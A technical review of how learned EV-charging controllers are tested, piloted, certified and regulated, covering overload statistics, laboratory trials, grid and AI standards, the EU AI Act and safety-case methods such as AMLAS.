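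These limits apply to *Real-World Tariff-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid-Stable OCPP EV Charging Networks* (Hossen, Ramasamy and colleagues, 2026), which describes its RL controller as validated on real data from chargers that use the Open Charge Point Protocol (OCPP). The controller combines a policy trained with PPO and a safety layer that enforces station and feeder limits.

The abstract describes an evaluation based on operating logs from several Malaysian sites. It mentions no commands sent to chargers, so the controller appears to have run only on recorded data. The controller cut peak demand by about 25% compared with a rule that shares power proportionally, and by nearly 40% compared with another rule. Some of this reduction may come from the controller intentionally delivering less energy in some cases. The controller broke no feeder or station limit, but this is mostly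 evidence about the safety layer, which cuts any command that would break one. It remains untested whether chargers would carry out the commands in time and whether drivers would accept the slower charging.

### Adding the wires

Power-flow co-simulation passes the charging load to a program that calculates the voltage across a network. Lee, Sharma and colleagues added one day of charging from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory to a 240-node model of an Iowa network, behind a 225 kVA transformer. Uncontrolled charging overloaded the transformer and lowered the minimum voltage to below 0.93 of nominal. Model predictive control (MPC) that flattened the load kept the minimum voltage at 0.965 of nominal, the same as with no cars.

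The test was easier than real operation in three ways. The MPC knew the building's load in advance. The charging sessions came from September 2019 and the other load from September 2017, so no heatwave could affect both. ACN-Sim simulated the whole day before the grid program calculated the voltages, so the test could not cover chargers that slow down when their voltage drops.

In *Machine Learning-Based Control of Electric Vehicle Charging for Practical Distribution Systems*, Calero, Cañizares and colleagues (2024) worked with industry partners on a reinforcement learning controller that limits transformer overload and responds to demand-response requests. They verified it in simulation on a model of a real utility's grid.

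### How many clean days are enough?

Suppose a controller overloads the transformer on a share $p$ of days, and the days are independent. The chance of seeing no overload in $n$ days is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that a clean test can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Clean days in the test | Upper bound on bad days | Bad days still possible in ten years |
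|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 108 |
| 365 | 0.82% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 11 |
| 3,650 | 0.08% | 3 |
| 11,000 | 0.027% | 1 |

Showing that a controller causes an overload on fewer than one day in ten years takes about 11,000 days of testing without an overload, or 30 years at one site. If one overload occurs during the test, the test must run for about 17,300 days.

Testing many sites at once shortens a trial by less than the number of sites suggests. A thousand sites watched for 11 days give 11,000 site-days, but the sites share the same weather and holidays. If overloads at different sites on the same day have a correlation of only 0.1, those site-days provide about as much information as 109 independent ones.

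Repeating a test with more training seeds doesn't add days either. Each seed gives a differently trained controller, which shows how much the result depends on luck in training, but every controller faces the same weather and the same cars. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues tested five seeds on one set of 100 days. Treating the 500 results as independent days would wrongly shrink the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures from 3% to 0.6%.

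A simulator can easily produce 11,000 days, which is about a million quarter-hour steps, the length of one training run on the 42 kW site. But most of them are ordinary days on which no reasonable controller would fail. In the earlier example, the worst conditions occurred on five evenings a year. A controller that overloaded the transformer on all five would still pass a 100-day test about a quarter of the time.

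Stress tests concentrate on evenings when the grid is heavily loaded. If overloads happen only on those evenings, and there are about seven a year, one bad day in ten years is equivalent to one failure in 50 stressed evenings. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate on stressed evenings is below 2%, a developer needs about 149 of them without a failure, instead of about 11,000 randomly chosen days. The test should still include some ordinary days to check that overloads don't happen then.

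Importance sampling makes this calculation more general. The simulator draws stressed days more often than they occur, and the developer gives each day a weight to correct for it:

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\text{overload on day }i]\;\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

$x_i$ stands for the conditions on day $i$, $f$ is how often they occur in reality, and $g$ is how often the simulator draws them. Suppose half of 1,000 simulated days are stressed, but only 1.37% of real days are. Each stressed day has a weight of 0.027 and each ordinary day a weight of 1.97. If ten stressed days end in overload, the estimate is 0.027%, or about one overload day in ten years. Ordinary sampling would need about 36,500 days to observe ten overloads.

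However, the estimate would rise to about eight bad days in ten years if a single ordinary day also ended in overload. The method also depends on knowing how often stressed evenings occur, and history is a poor guide to that when the number of cars on a street is growing. The estimate also leaves out any combination of conditions that the simulator never draws.

### Real chargers in the laboratory

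Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real equipment to a simulated grid, which can reproduce faults that no network company would allow on a real street. Researchers at the Technical University of Denmark instead connected two prototype chargers and four cars to a small real grid with solar panels and a wind turbine. Malkova, Striani and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory Validation of Electric Vehicle Smart Charging Strategies*, report tests lasting 55 minutes in total. The controller used a set of rules with a standard feedback loop and sent commands through a cloud server and a mobile network.

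In the overload test, the researchers set the transformer's limit at 10 kW, far below its real rating of 200 kVA. Two cars were charging at 5 kW each when another 40 kW load came on. The cars stopped charging about five seconds later and resumed eight seconds after the load disappeared. In Argonne's direct tests, cars followed a lowered limit within 1.5 seconds on average, so much of the delay probably came from the measurements, the server and the mobile link. In another test, the chargers followed solar and wind output with a lag of five to seven seconds and missed one short burst entirely.

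The researchers then removed the mobile network card from one charger and added 45 kW of load. The car kept charging at 6.5 kW for more than five minutes, until someone unplugged it, while the transformer ran about 40 kW over its set limit. Malkova and colleagues count this as a success because the lost connection did not leave the driver without energy. The same behavior would be a failure on a transformer close to its real limit, and a command that expires after a few minutes would have prevented it.

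Testing on hardware also exposed an error that a simulator with identical cars would have missed. The chargers treated every car as three-phase, but two of the four were single-phase and drew only a third of the power allotted to them. With all four cars charging, the controller's figures added up to 34 kW, close to the 36.6 kW fuse limit, while the cars drew about 22 kW. The error did not overload the fuse, but it left a third of the connection's capacity unused.

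EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, tested a faster method on commercial cars and a real grid. *Experimental Validation of the Real-Time Control of an Electric-Vehicle Charging Station* describes an optimiser that computes new charging powers in less than a second. It tracks a total charging power set by the grid's main controller, divides that power among the cars in proportion to their needs, and avoids frequent changes that would wear the batteries. The researchers had to deal with cars that responded late and inexactly, and conclude that the method is ready for field use.

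### Shadow mode and a capped pilot

In shadow mode, a new controller receives a site's live data, but the old one keeps control. If the learned policy on the 42 kW site requests 22 kW for the cars while the homes use 23 kW, the log records a total of 45 kW, which would have been an overload had the new controller been in charge. Counting such cases needs no special equipment, and live data include the late readings and unplanned absences that simulators tend to omit.

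The log from a shadow run is less useful for finding errors that build up over time, because the old controller still decides when cars charge. If the policy would have finished charging three cars by 5 p.m. but the old controller delayed them, the policy faces a backlog at 6 p.m. that it would not have created. The policy might also have caused a backlog of its own that the log doesn't show. A shadow run from April to September includes no winter evenings.

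A pilot gives the new controller control of a few sites while limiting the damage it can do. Homes on the 42 kW site never use more than 33 kW in total, so the operator could cap all charging at 9 kW. No command could then overload the transformer, except during a demand-response event. But 9 kW is enough for only two cars at the minimum current, so the operator would learn little about how the controller manages an evening when many cars are plugged in. The operator would have to raise the cap in steps and collect evidence at each one.

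The fairest way to compare an old and a new controller is to switch between them on randomly chosen days. In EV2Gym's runs with 20 chargers, the energy delivered varied from run to run by about 21% of its average. With that much variation, a pilot would need around eight weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 16% difference in energy delivered. Detecting a 5% difference would take about a year and a half. Neither pilot would be long enough to measure the rate of rare overloads.

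The choice of sites matters as much as the length of the pilot. If a utility installs a controller in 1,000 homes on 1,000 different streets, each transformer carries one extra 7 kW car, and the pilot can't show a synchronised peak. The same controller in all 40 homes on one street could add 280 kW at once. A pilot should therefore include every home on at least one street.

Finding faults that affect only some equipment instead requires testing at a wide range of sites. If an update fails on one charger model that 1 site in 200 uses, a pilot at 20 sites has a 90% chance of missing the fault. Detecting it with 95% probability takes about 600 sites. This is one reason to release updates in growing batches, with a way to return every charger to the previous version.

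### Years of operation

The Caltech network has the best-documented record of automated charging in daily use. It opened in 2016 with 54 chargers in one garage, and by 2020 it had 126, plus five fast chargers, in three garages. It had delivered 1,103 MWh by July 2020. The original 54 chargers could draw 362 kW together, but they share a 150 kVA transformer. Li and Sun write that the site has used model predictive control since 2018.

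Operating the site revealed problems that theoretical models had left out. A car draws less current as its battery fills, so part of its allotted capacity goes unused. The controller now lowers that car's limit to about one amp above what it is drawing and gives the spare capacity to other cars. It also tries to keep every unfinished car charging at some minimum rate, because repeated stops wear out the chargers' switches and can send drivers a false message that charging has ended.

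Lee and colleagues simulated the site's profit by replaying its charging sessions from September 2018. They estimated a profit of $2,600 for the month with MPC, against $763 without control. With ideal batteries and chargers, the simulated profit was $2,835, so ignoring the equipment's real behaviour would have overstated profit by 9%.

Long operation at one site is also weak evidence about rare overloads. Even after five years without an overload, the true average rate could be as high as one every 20 months, at 95% confidence. Conditions would have changed during those years because of the new fee and the pandemic.

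The German software company SAP tested another charging system for a year at its headquarters in Walldorf. Frendo, Gaertner and Stuckenschmidt (2021) published the algorithm, a heuristic that plans each car's charging, in *Open source algorithm for smart charging of electric vehicle fleets*. According to *Improving smart charging for electric vehicle fleets*, the scheduler served six charging stations that shared a connection able to supply only two cars at a time. Malkova and colleagues point out that the algorithm aimed to satisfy drivers and did not consider services to the grid.

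The same group also trained models on past charging sessions to predict how a car's power draw falls as its battery fills (Frendo, Graf and colleagues, 2020, *Data-driven smart charging for heterogeneous electric vehicle fleets*). The scheduler can use these predictions to use more of the connection's capacity, but the heuristic still issues the commands.

Other trials measured the effect on peak demand. In the California Energy Commission's *Smart Charging Electric Vehicles and Driver Engagement* (2019), managed charging cut demand at a group of public chargers from 24.2 to 10.0 kW between 8 and 11 a.m. On fast chargers, the largest reduction was 20 kW, nearly half their normal power, but the median was 4.3 kW. The largest trial that Lee and colleagues list is My Electric Avenue, a British project that controlled the charging of 200 Nissan Leafs to relieve congestion on local networks.

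### Has a learned policy controlled real chargers?

The trials at Caltech, SAP, EPFL and the Danish laboratory used rules, heuristics and optimisers rather than learned policies. Any machine learning was limited to forecasting. Published trials from 2025 and 2026 in which a learned policy controlled real chargers are hard to find.

Utilities and aggregators seldom publish their algorithms, so a learned policy may already be running in one of the large managed-charging programmes. The technical obstacles to an open trial are modest. The Caltech group's ACN-Live framework lets researchers run an algorithm on the group's real chargers, using the same code as in ACN-Sim.

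The evidence for learned control of transmission grids also comes mainly from simulation. One example is HADREC, an emergency control system based on deep reinforcement learning. It is included in a report for the US Department of Energy, *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021). According to the report, control-room staff are traditionally hesitant to accept new automation, and they expect a tool to be accurate, to be available around the clock, and to let them take manual control if it malfunctions.

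The last requirement is hard for an emergency controller to meet because it may have to disconnect customers within seconds of a fault, before an operator could judge whether the command is right. Operators can only disable it in advance or reverse its actions afterwards, so most of their confidence has to come from tests that include the voltage and frequency swings Grid2Op leaves out.

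## Which standards and laws apply to automated charging control?

No major standard deals specifically with a neural network that sets charging power. Existing rules instead cover the charger, the current limiter, the security of the server, or the company that runs the grid. A controller can therefore run on certified equipment even though no outsider has examined how it makes decisions. Many of these standards are also voluntary until a law, a grid company or a customer's contract makes them binding.

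### Chargers, inverters and power limiters

IEC 61851, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the main international standard for charging equipment. The third edition of its general part dates from 2017. A laboratory that certifies a charger checks that it supplies no voltage until a car is properly connected and earthed, and that it cuts the power within a tenth of a second if the pilot signal breaks off.

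The laboratory also checks the signal. The charger encodes the current limit in a square wave, as the percentage of time the wave spends at its high level. Up to 51 amps, each percentage point stands for 0.6 amps, so 10% means 6 amps and 26.7% means 16 amps. A car has five seconds to follow a new limit.

Compliance with IEC 61851 does not depend on whether the charging limit is sensible. Twenty chargers that correctly offer 11 kW each on the 42 kW transformer all comply, even though together they could draw 220 kW.

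A car that feeds power back to the grid counts as a small power plant, so more rules apply to it. The main one in the United States is IEEE 1547, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The 2018 edition, amended in 2020, is binding where a state or utility adopts it. It requires equipment to stay connected through short voltage dips and disconnect in longer or deeper ones. By default, equipment waits five minutes after an outage before exporting power, then ramps up over another five. If the grid operator lowers the export limit, the equipment must comply within 30 seconds. The standard doesn't cover chargers that only draw power, so it has no equivalent of the fault behaviour that NERC recommends for charging.

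Laboratories certify inverters against these requirements under UL 1741, from the US standards and testing organisation UL. Supplement SB of the third edition, published in 2021, contains the tests that match IEEE 1547-2018. UL 1741 suits DC chargers, which contain the inverter. With an AC charger, the inverter is in the car, and the car-industry standard SAE J3072 covers it.

IEEE 1547 would restrict learned controllers that replace an inverter's prescribed voltage response. When an inverter regulates voltage through reactive power, the standard requires its response to follow a curve defined by four points. The neural voltage controllers of Cui, Yuan and their colleagues would replace that curve with a learned one. A utility could still let a learned controller adjust the four points from outside the inverter, because the standard requires a communication interface for changing settings.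 Laboratory tests would then cover how the inverter responds to its settings, but not the person or system that chooses them.

UL 3141 comes closest to testing whether a crowded site stays within its current limit. It covers power control systems, which measure current and hold it at or below a set value. UL first issued it in 2024 as an "outline of investigation", a set of test requirements that can precede a full standard. Before that, UL tested such systems under an addition to UL 1741, which allowed them up to 30 seconds to bring the current back under the limit after a change in load. The tests also cover lost sensor signals.

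Such a limiter can replace thicker cable. The US National Electrical Code lets an installer size the supply to a group of chargers for the highest load that an energy management system permits, and the international wiring rules, IEC 60364, have a similar provision. Twenty 11 kW ports would otherwise need a supply rated for 220 kW. Load control makes a much smaller supply legal, but the wiring's safety then depends partly on software.

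Operators have a good practical reason to keep a learned policy separate from the certified limiter. The laboratory does not need to examine a policy that only sends requests to the limiter, but if the policy were itself the limiter, the laboratory would have to certify a function that changes with every retraining. Even with a separate limiter, the certificate covers only the cable that the limiter measures, so on the 42 kW site it would not cover the homes.

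### Safety functions

Functional safety deals with equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm, such as an emergency stop. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, whose second edition dates from 2010. Engineers identify a hazard, define a function that prevents it, and work out how reliable that function must be. They express this as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1, the least demanding, to 4.

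A headroom projection on a busy site would have to act more than once a year, and for such a function SIL 1 allows between 1 and 10 dangerous failures per million hours of operation. The upper end is one failure in 11.4 years. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years at one site.

IEC 61508 offers alternatives to such tests. For hardware, engineers add up the known failure rates of the components. For software, which doesn't wear out, the standard prescribes development methods such as written requirements, code that reviewers can trace back to those requirements, and systematic tests of each module. These methods become stricter at higher safety integrity levels.

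A neural network fits neither approach, because its weights have no known failure rate and no reviewer could trace any of the 117,634 parameters in the 42 kW site's policy to a requirement. The 2010 edition's list of software design techniques mentions AI only for correcting faults, and advises against that use at SIL 2 and above.

The headroom projection is a few lines of arithmetic, so its software could probably meet SIL 1 easily. The household meter and its data link would be harder to qualify, because the safety function includes everything it needs to act. Charge point operators generally have no legal duty to apply IEC 61508 to transformer overload, and the learned charging controllers described in this literature do not appear to have been assessed against it.

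ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, addresses AI in functional safety directly. It classifies the technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it fully, only with additional measures, or not at all. It also classifies the role the AI plays:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in charging |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety system while it runs | HetGPS's learned limit on how far its filter may change a command |
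| B | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A program that proposes settings for a current limiter |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it | A learned policy whose commands pass through a headroom projection |
| D | Outside and isolated from it | A chatbot that answers drivers' questions |

Level C suits the learned policy because a poor policy makes the safety layer intervene more often, and a fault in that layer would matter each time it intervenes.

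TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements that a laboratory could certify a product against. ISO and IEC have been preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, with requirements.

### Security

IEC 62443 is the main series of security standards for industrial control systems. Separate parts cover the owner's security programme (revised in 2024), complete systems (2013), the supplier's development process (2018) and individual components (2019). Its four security levels correspond to increasingly serious threats, from accidental or casual misuse at level 1 to attacks by well-funded specialists at level 4.

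Under this standard, a careful operator would check that new neural network weights came from the vendor unaltered. The check wouldn't show whether the weights overload transformers. A vendor's own faulty update, such as the clock error that moves a whole fleet's charging to the evening peak, would pass because it would be properly signed.

False measurements are harder to deal with than false commands. Suppose an attacker changes the household reading on the 42 kW site from 33 kW to 13 kW. With a 5% margin, the headroom projection allows 26.9 kW of charging, and the true load reaches 59.9 kW even though every command is authentic and the safety layer works as designed. The security standard helps if it keeps the attacker away from the meter. If an attacker gets through, only a plausibility check would help, such as comparing the reading with the usual load at that hour.

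The EU network code on cybersecurity for electricity can cover operators of recharging points and aggregators. Its duties apply to those that national authorities classify as having a high or critical impact on the electricity supply.

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with partner agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment, including charging servers. The four principles are to understand the risks of AI, decide whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and safe failure. The agencies advise strongly against letting large language models make safety decisions, but charging policies are much smaller networks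 of a different kind.

These principles apply more directly to a learned policy than IEC 62443 does, because they cover how a model behaves as well as who can access it. Under them, operators should test AI before installation, monitor its performance afterwards and keep a way to operate without it. However, the principles are advisory and include no certification, thresholds or inspections.

### Why NERC's standards rarely reach chargers

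NERC's reliability standards are mandatory in the United States, and utilities can face large fines for breaking them. They rest on a 2005 amendment to the Federal Power Act, which covers the bulk power system and excludes facilities used for local distribution. In practice, NERC's jurisdiction mostly begins at 100 kV, while the lines that feed street transformers usually run at 4 to 35 kV.

The standards also apply to companies according to the functions NERC has registered them for, such as owning transmission lines or operating generators. NERC has no registration category for charge point operators or charging aggregators. Larger distribution utilities do register, but their duties mainly concern protection equipment, exchanging planning data and disconnecting customers in emergencies.

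Under the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) security standards, a control centre that operates 1,500 MW or more of generation in one interconnection is rated at least "medium impact" and has corresponding duties on access, monitoring and recovery. A company that controls the charging of 214,000 cars at 7 kW each can switch about 1,500 MW of load but has no CIP duties.

CIP also contains the nearest thing to a binding rule on software updates. Owners of medium- and high-impact systems must authorise and document changes to their recorded baseline software, and owners of high-impact systems must also test each change before making it. But that test is meant to confirm that the change doesn't weaken the system's security controls. Even if CIP covered charging servers, a retrained policy could pass the test without anyone measuring its effect on a transformer.

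NERC can still study problems outside its jurisdiction. NERC's *Electric Vehicle Risk Profiles and Prioritization* (2025) describes 20 risks that a task force identified and ranked. One is that nobody clearly has authority over chargers in normal or emergency conditions. A charger might receive conflicting commands during a disturbance, with a utility programme requiring the car to stop charging and another organisation requiring it to ride through. A car might also be registered with both an aggregator and a demand-response programme, so that planners count its flexibility twice.

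The task force adds an example from inside a single utility, where the department that connects customers might sign an agreement with a charging depot that lets the utility reduce the depot's load. If the control room doesn't know about the agreement, nobody will use it in an emergency. The task force lists weak security standardisation as a separate risk, and advises a NERC subcommittee to work out how operators should prioritise EV charging in an emergency.

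A draft of a second paper, on ways to reduce these risks, opened for comment on 18 June 2026, according to PJM's *Reliability Compliance Update* (2026). Neither paper creates obligations for charging companies.

NERC is also working on standards for large electricity users. Mali (2026), in *Reliability Compliance Update*, describes a standards project on "computational loads", a response to data centres and cryptocurrency mines connecting at unprecedented scale and speed. *Recent NERC Action Regarding Large Load* (New York State Reliability Council [NYSRC], 2026) reports that NERC is creating a new category of registered company, the Large Load Entity. NERC's definitions are based on computational loads, so even a very large truck-charging depot would probably not be covered. The project does show that NERC can extend its rules to large electricity users when it considers the risk serious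 enough. Thousands of small chargers under one company's control would be harder to cover, because each is connected to the excluded distribution network.

### NERC's advice on AI in control rooms

In November 2024 NERC published a white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations*, for the staff who run transmission grids. It treats AI as an aid to human operators and advises that operators have the final say. It gives as much attention to the operators as to the models, noting that operators need to understand what a tool can and can't do, and that they may stop checking a tool that is usually right. The white paper is not a NERC standard, so utilities don't have to follow it.

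Later documents also have machine learning advise and people decide. ERCOT's 2025 paper presents machine learning as decision support that gives operators recommendations in critical moments. A March briefing by Texas RE (2026), the body that enforces NERC's standards in Texas, describes AI as statistics and computing at scale that supports human decisions. The CISA principles also call for AI to fail safely. None of these documents sets binding rules on how a grid company may use AI. NERC's new computational-load project does not either, because it concerns the electricity that AI consumes.

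Giving people the final say over each decision is hard in charging. The controller on the 42 kW site sends up to 1,920 commands a day, one for each of twenty ports every quarter-hour. A company with a thousand such sites would send nearly two million, too many for people to approve one at a time. Human control of charging therefore has to mean that people set the limits in advance, see when the safety layer or fallback is acting unusually often, and can switch off the learned policy.

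### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only law discussed here that regulates AI specifically. Point 2 of its Annex III lists AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply.

The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. For AI built into products that already fall under EU product-safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. That later date could matter to charger manufacturers because those product laws include the one on radio equipment.

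Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) from the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald. For learned controllers, much depends on what counts as a significant design change. Retraining the same network on another year of data might not count, but replacing a forecaster with a network that commands the chargers presumably would.

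A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works, ensure it keeps logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. For critical infrastructure, the provider assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. A provider could therefore describe its retraining procedure in the first assessment, with the tests each new version must pass, and then update the controller within those bounds.

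Three conditions decide whether a system falls into the category, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026):

- Its intended use is as a safety component.
- That use concerns the management and operation of one of the listed kinds of infrastructure.
- The organisation using it is one that a member state has designated as a critical entity under a separate EU directive.

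The last condition excludes many charging companies. The draft lists the electricity businesses that states may designate, including suppliers, network operators, aggregators and providers of demand response. It doesn't name charge point operators, though one that also sells its customers' flexibility might qualify as an aggregator. As McCann FitzGerald points out, the same system falls outside the category if the company using it isn't designated. The system's supplier may not know whether a customer is designated, because a critical entity need not disclose its status.

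### Is a charging optimiser a safety component?

Under the draft, an AI system counts as a safety component only if it itself keeps the infrastructure physically intact, by averting or containing dangers that could injure people or damage property. AI that only informs, organises or optimises does not count.

On that test, there is a straightforward case that a charging optimiser falls outside the category, because its job is to cut costs or follow purchased power, while the limiter and the fuse provide protection. The draft excludes a system that forecasts demand to optimise the grid while other equipment handles the core safety functions. It also excludes a forecaster of grid imbalances, even though a malfunction could affect the grid's stability, because the link between the system and the harm is indirect. An assessor should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the damage.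 The category is meant for failures that endanger people on a large scale, which an overheated street transformer seldom does.

Unlike the imbalance forecaster, which only gives advice, a charging policy acts, and the draft treats systems that act more strictly than those that only advise. In its road-traffic examples, a platform that analyses traffic flow without triggering any changes is outside the category, while a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is inside it, partly because a malfunction could cause accidents or block ambulances. The learned policy on the 42 kW site resembles the system that adjusts the lights.

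The backup argument also fails on some sites. On the 42 kW site, only software keeps charging within the transformer's limit, and the fuse would not react to a moderate overload or to low voltage. If the policy has been trained to respect that limit and nothing else enforces it, then one of its functions is controlling damage to property, which is on the draft's list of safety functions. The objection about scale also weakens when one vendor's network runs at thousands of sites.

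The Act's wording supports a broader reading. As adopted in 2024, Article 3(14) defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function *or* whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The draft concentrates on protective functions, but an optimiser with no protective function could still meet the second half of the definition, since a bad command can overload a transformer. Taken literally, that half would cover almost any powerful controller, which is probably why the Commission wants a narrower test. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the companion volume on general principles, explains that the draft isn't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

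Under the draft, a learned policy behind an independent limiter would most likely fall outside the high-risk category. The safety layer performs the protective function, but if it is a fixed formula, it isn't an AI system and the Act doesn't apply to it. A safety layer that contains a learned model, such as the HetGPS filter, is the most likely candidate for high-risk status, if a designated network company or aggregator runs it. Whether a learned policy is high-risk when it is the only protection is disputed.

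This usefully gives operators a reason to add a simple limiter. But classification also depends on intended use, which the provider describes in its documentation. If two companies sold the same neural network, one as a cost optimiser and the other as transformer protection, only the second company would have the duties.

The draft's other electricity examples aren't easy to tell apart either. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as the distribution of load, but in the same list, AI that detects anomalies for a human operator to check has no safety function. Before the draft appeared, the technology industry body DIGITALEUROPE had asked for "clear and proportionate AI risk classification" in energy in its *Roadmap for digitalisation and AI in energy* (2025). The draft is arguably proportionate, but its classification of controllers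 that act on equipment isn't yet clear.

### New York's inquiry

On 17 September 2026 the New York State Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, launched an audit of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI. It cited new risks to critical infrastructure and a "growing dependency" (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Utilities will have to report on their AI twice a year, a requirement that *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) describes as one of the first of its kind in the country.

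*New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) reports that the uses that prompted the inquiry include facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. Charging control is not among them. Many managed-charging programmes also run on the systems of aggregators or software vendors, so their controllers would not appear in the reports if the reporting duty covers only systems that a utility operates itself.

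A reporting duty could give a regulator a list of the learned systems in use, which no other rule here provides, though it would not test those systems. For charging, the most useful entries would be the number of cars under each controller, how often its safety layer acts, and the date of its last retraining. If a vendor retrains monthly, a report filed every six months would soon be out of date.

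### Coverage of each rule

The table shows what each rule covers on a site where a learned policy sends commands to the chargers through a safety layer. "Security only" means the rule requires protection against tampering but no check of how well the system controls charging. For comparison, the table includes the British randomised delay, the German cap on charging power and the charging protocol OCPP, all described earlier.

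| Rule | Charger or inverter | Safety layer | Learned policy | Updates to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61851 | Yes | No | No | No |
| IEEE 1547 and UL 1741 | Yes, if the car can export power | Only the inverter's built-in functions | No | No |
| UL 3141 | The limiter's sensors and controls | Yes, if certified as a power control system | No, if separate from the limiter | No, if separate from the limiter |
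| IEC 61508 (usually voluntary here) | Parts that perform a safety function | Yes | Only as part of a safety function, where it fits badly | As for the policy |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | Guidance, if the layer uses AI | Guidance | Guidance |
| IEC 62443 (usually voluntary here) | Security only | Security only | Security only | Security only |
| CISA-led principles | No | Advice | Advice | Advice |
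| NERC standards, including CIP | No, on distribution networks | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Only AI in a regulated product, from 2 August 2028 | If it uses AI and a critical entity runs it | Probably not, if a separate layer gives the protection | New assessment only for a high-risk system and an unplanned major change |
| New York reporting duty | No | Possibly, if a utility runs it and it uses AI | Possibly, if a utility runs it | No test of updates |
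| British delay, German cap, OCPP | Yes | Supply some of the limits or fallbacks | No | No |

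## How would an operator argue that a controller is safe, and keep the argument valid?

Test results, proofs and certificates each cover part of a charging system. An assurance case is a written argument that together they are enough. It starts with a claim about the whole system, such as "charging does not overload this transformer", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claims. For example, 100 simulated days without an overload support a claim about a real street only if the simulated evenings resemble the real ones, and that resemblance needs its own evidence. Engineers often call an assurance case about safety a safety case, and many draw it as a tree of claims.

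### AMLAS, a method for machine-learned parts

The University of York publishes a method for the learned part of such a case, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, each of which produces evidence and a section of the argument:

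1. Scoping: decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned part has to meet.
2. Requirements: turn those into quantities that engineers can measure on the model.
3. Data: show that the training data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete.
4. Learning: train the model and record the design choices.
5. Verification: have people independent of the developers test the model or prove things about it.
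6. Deployment: install the model, test the whole system and monitor it in use.

If the team finds a problem at a later stage, it returns to an earlier one. The process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency braking.

AMLAS mainly addresses models that learn from a fixed set of examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to RL. In RL a simulator generates the data, so the data stage has to examine the simulator. For the 42 kW site, completeness would mean that the simulator produces cold evenings with a full car park and a reduced limit.

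Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle trained with DDPG. It has to reach its destination on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle on no more than 10% of missions. A separate team wrote the verification plan and kept it from the developers.

| Test | Reached destination | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
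| Developers, 1,000 random missions | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification team, 500 random missions | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification team, 250 missions starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed both random tests but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the data stage. Even the passes were weak evidence, because a result of 60.2% over 1,000 missions has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The 20-step limit also applies to every mission, but the tests report an average, so some missions probably exceeded it.

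The verification team also wrote the requirements as formulas for a model-checking program. The printed formulas swap the codes for arrival and collision, so taken literally they require the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of missions, but the reported results suggest that the program used the right codes. Hawkins and colleagues ask for a written justification that each formula matches its requirement, which should catch such errors.

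AMLAS covers only the learned component and takes the system's safety requirements as given. A vendor could complete all six AMLAS stages for a charging policy without examining the household meter. York's companion method for the whole system, SACE, has eight stages, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*.

### A case for the 42 kW transformer

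An operator could defend the claim that, within a stated operating range, charging never takes the transformer's load above 44 kW and never keeps it above 42 kW for more than 15 minutes at a time. Claiming that charging never overloads the transformer would be too strict, because household load can rise between two commands.

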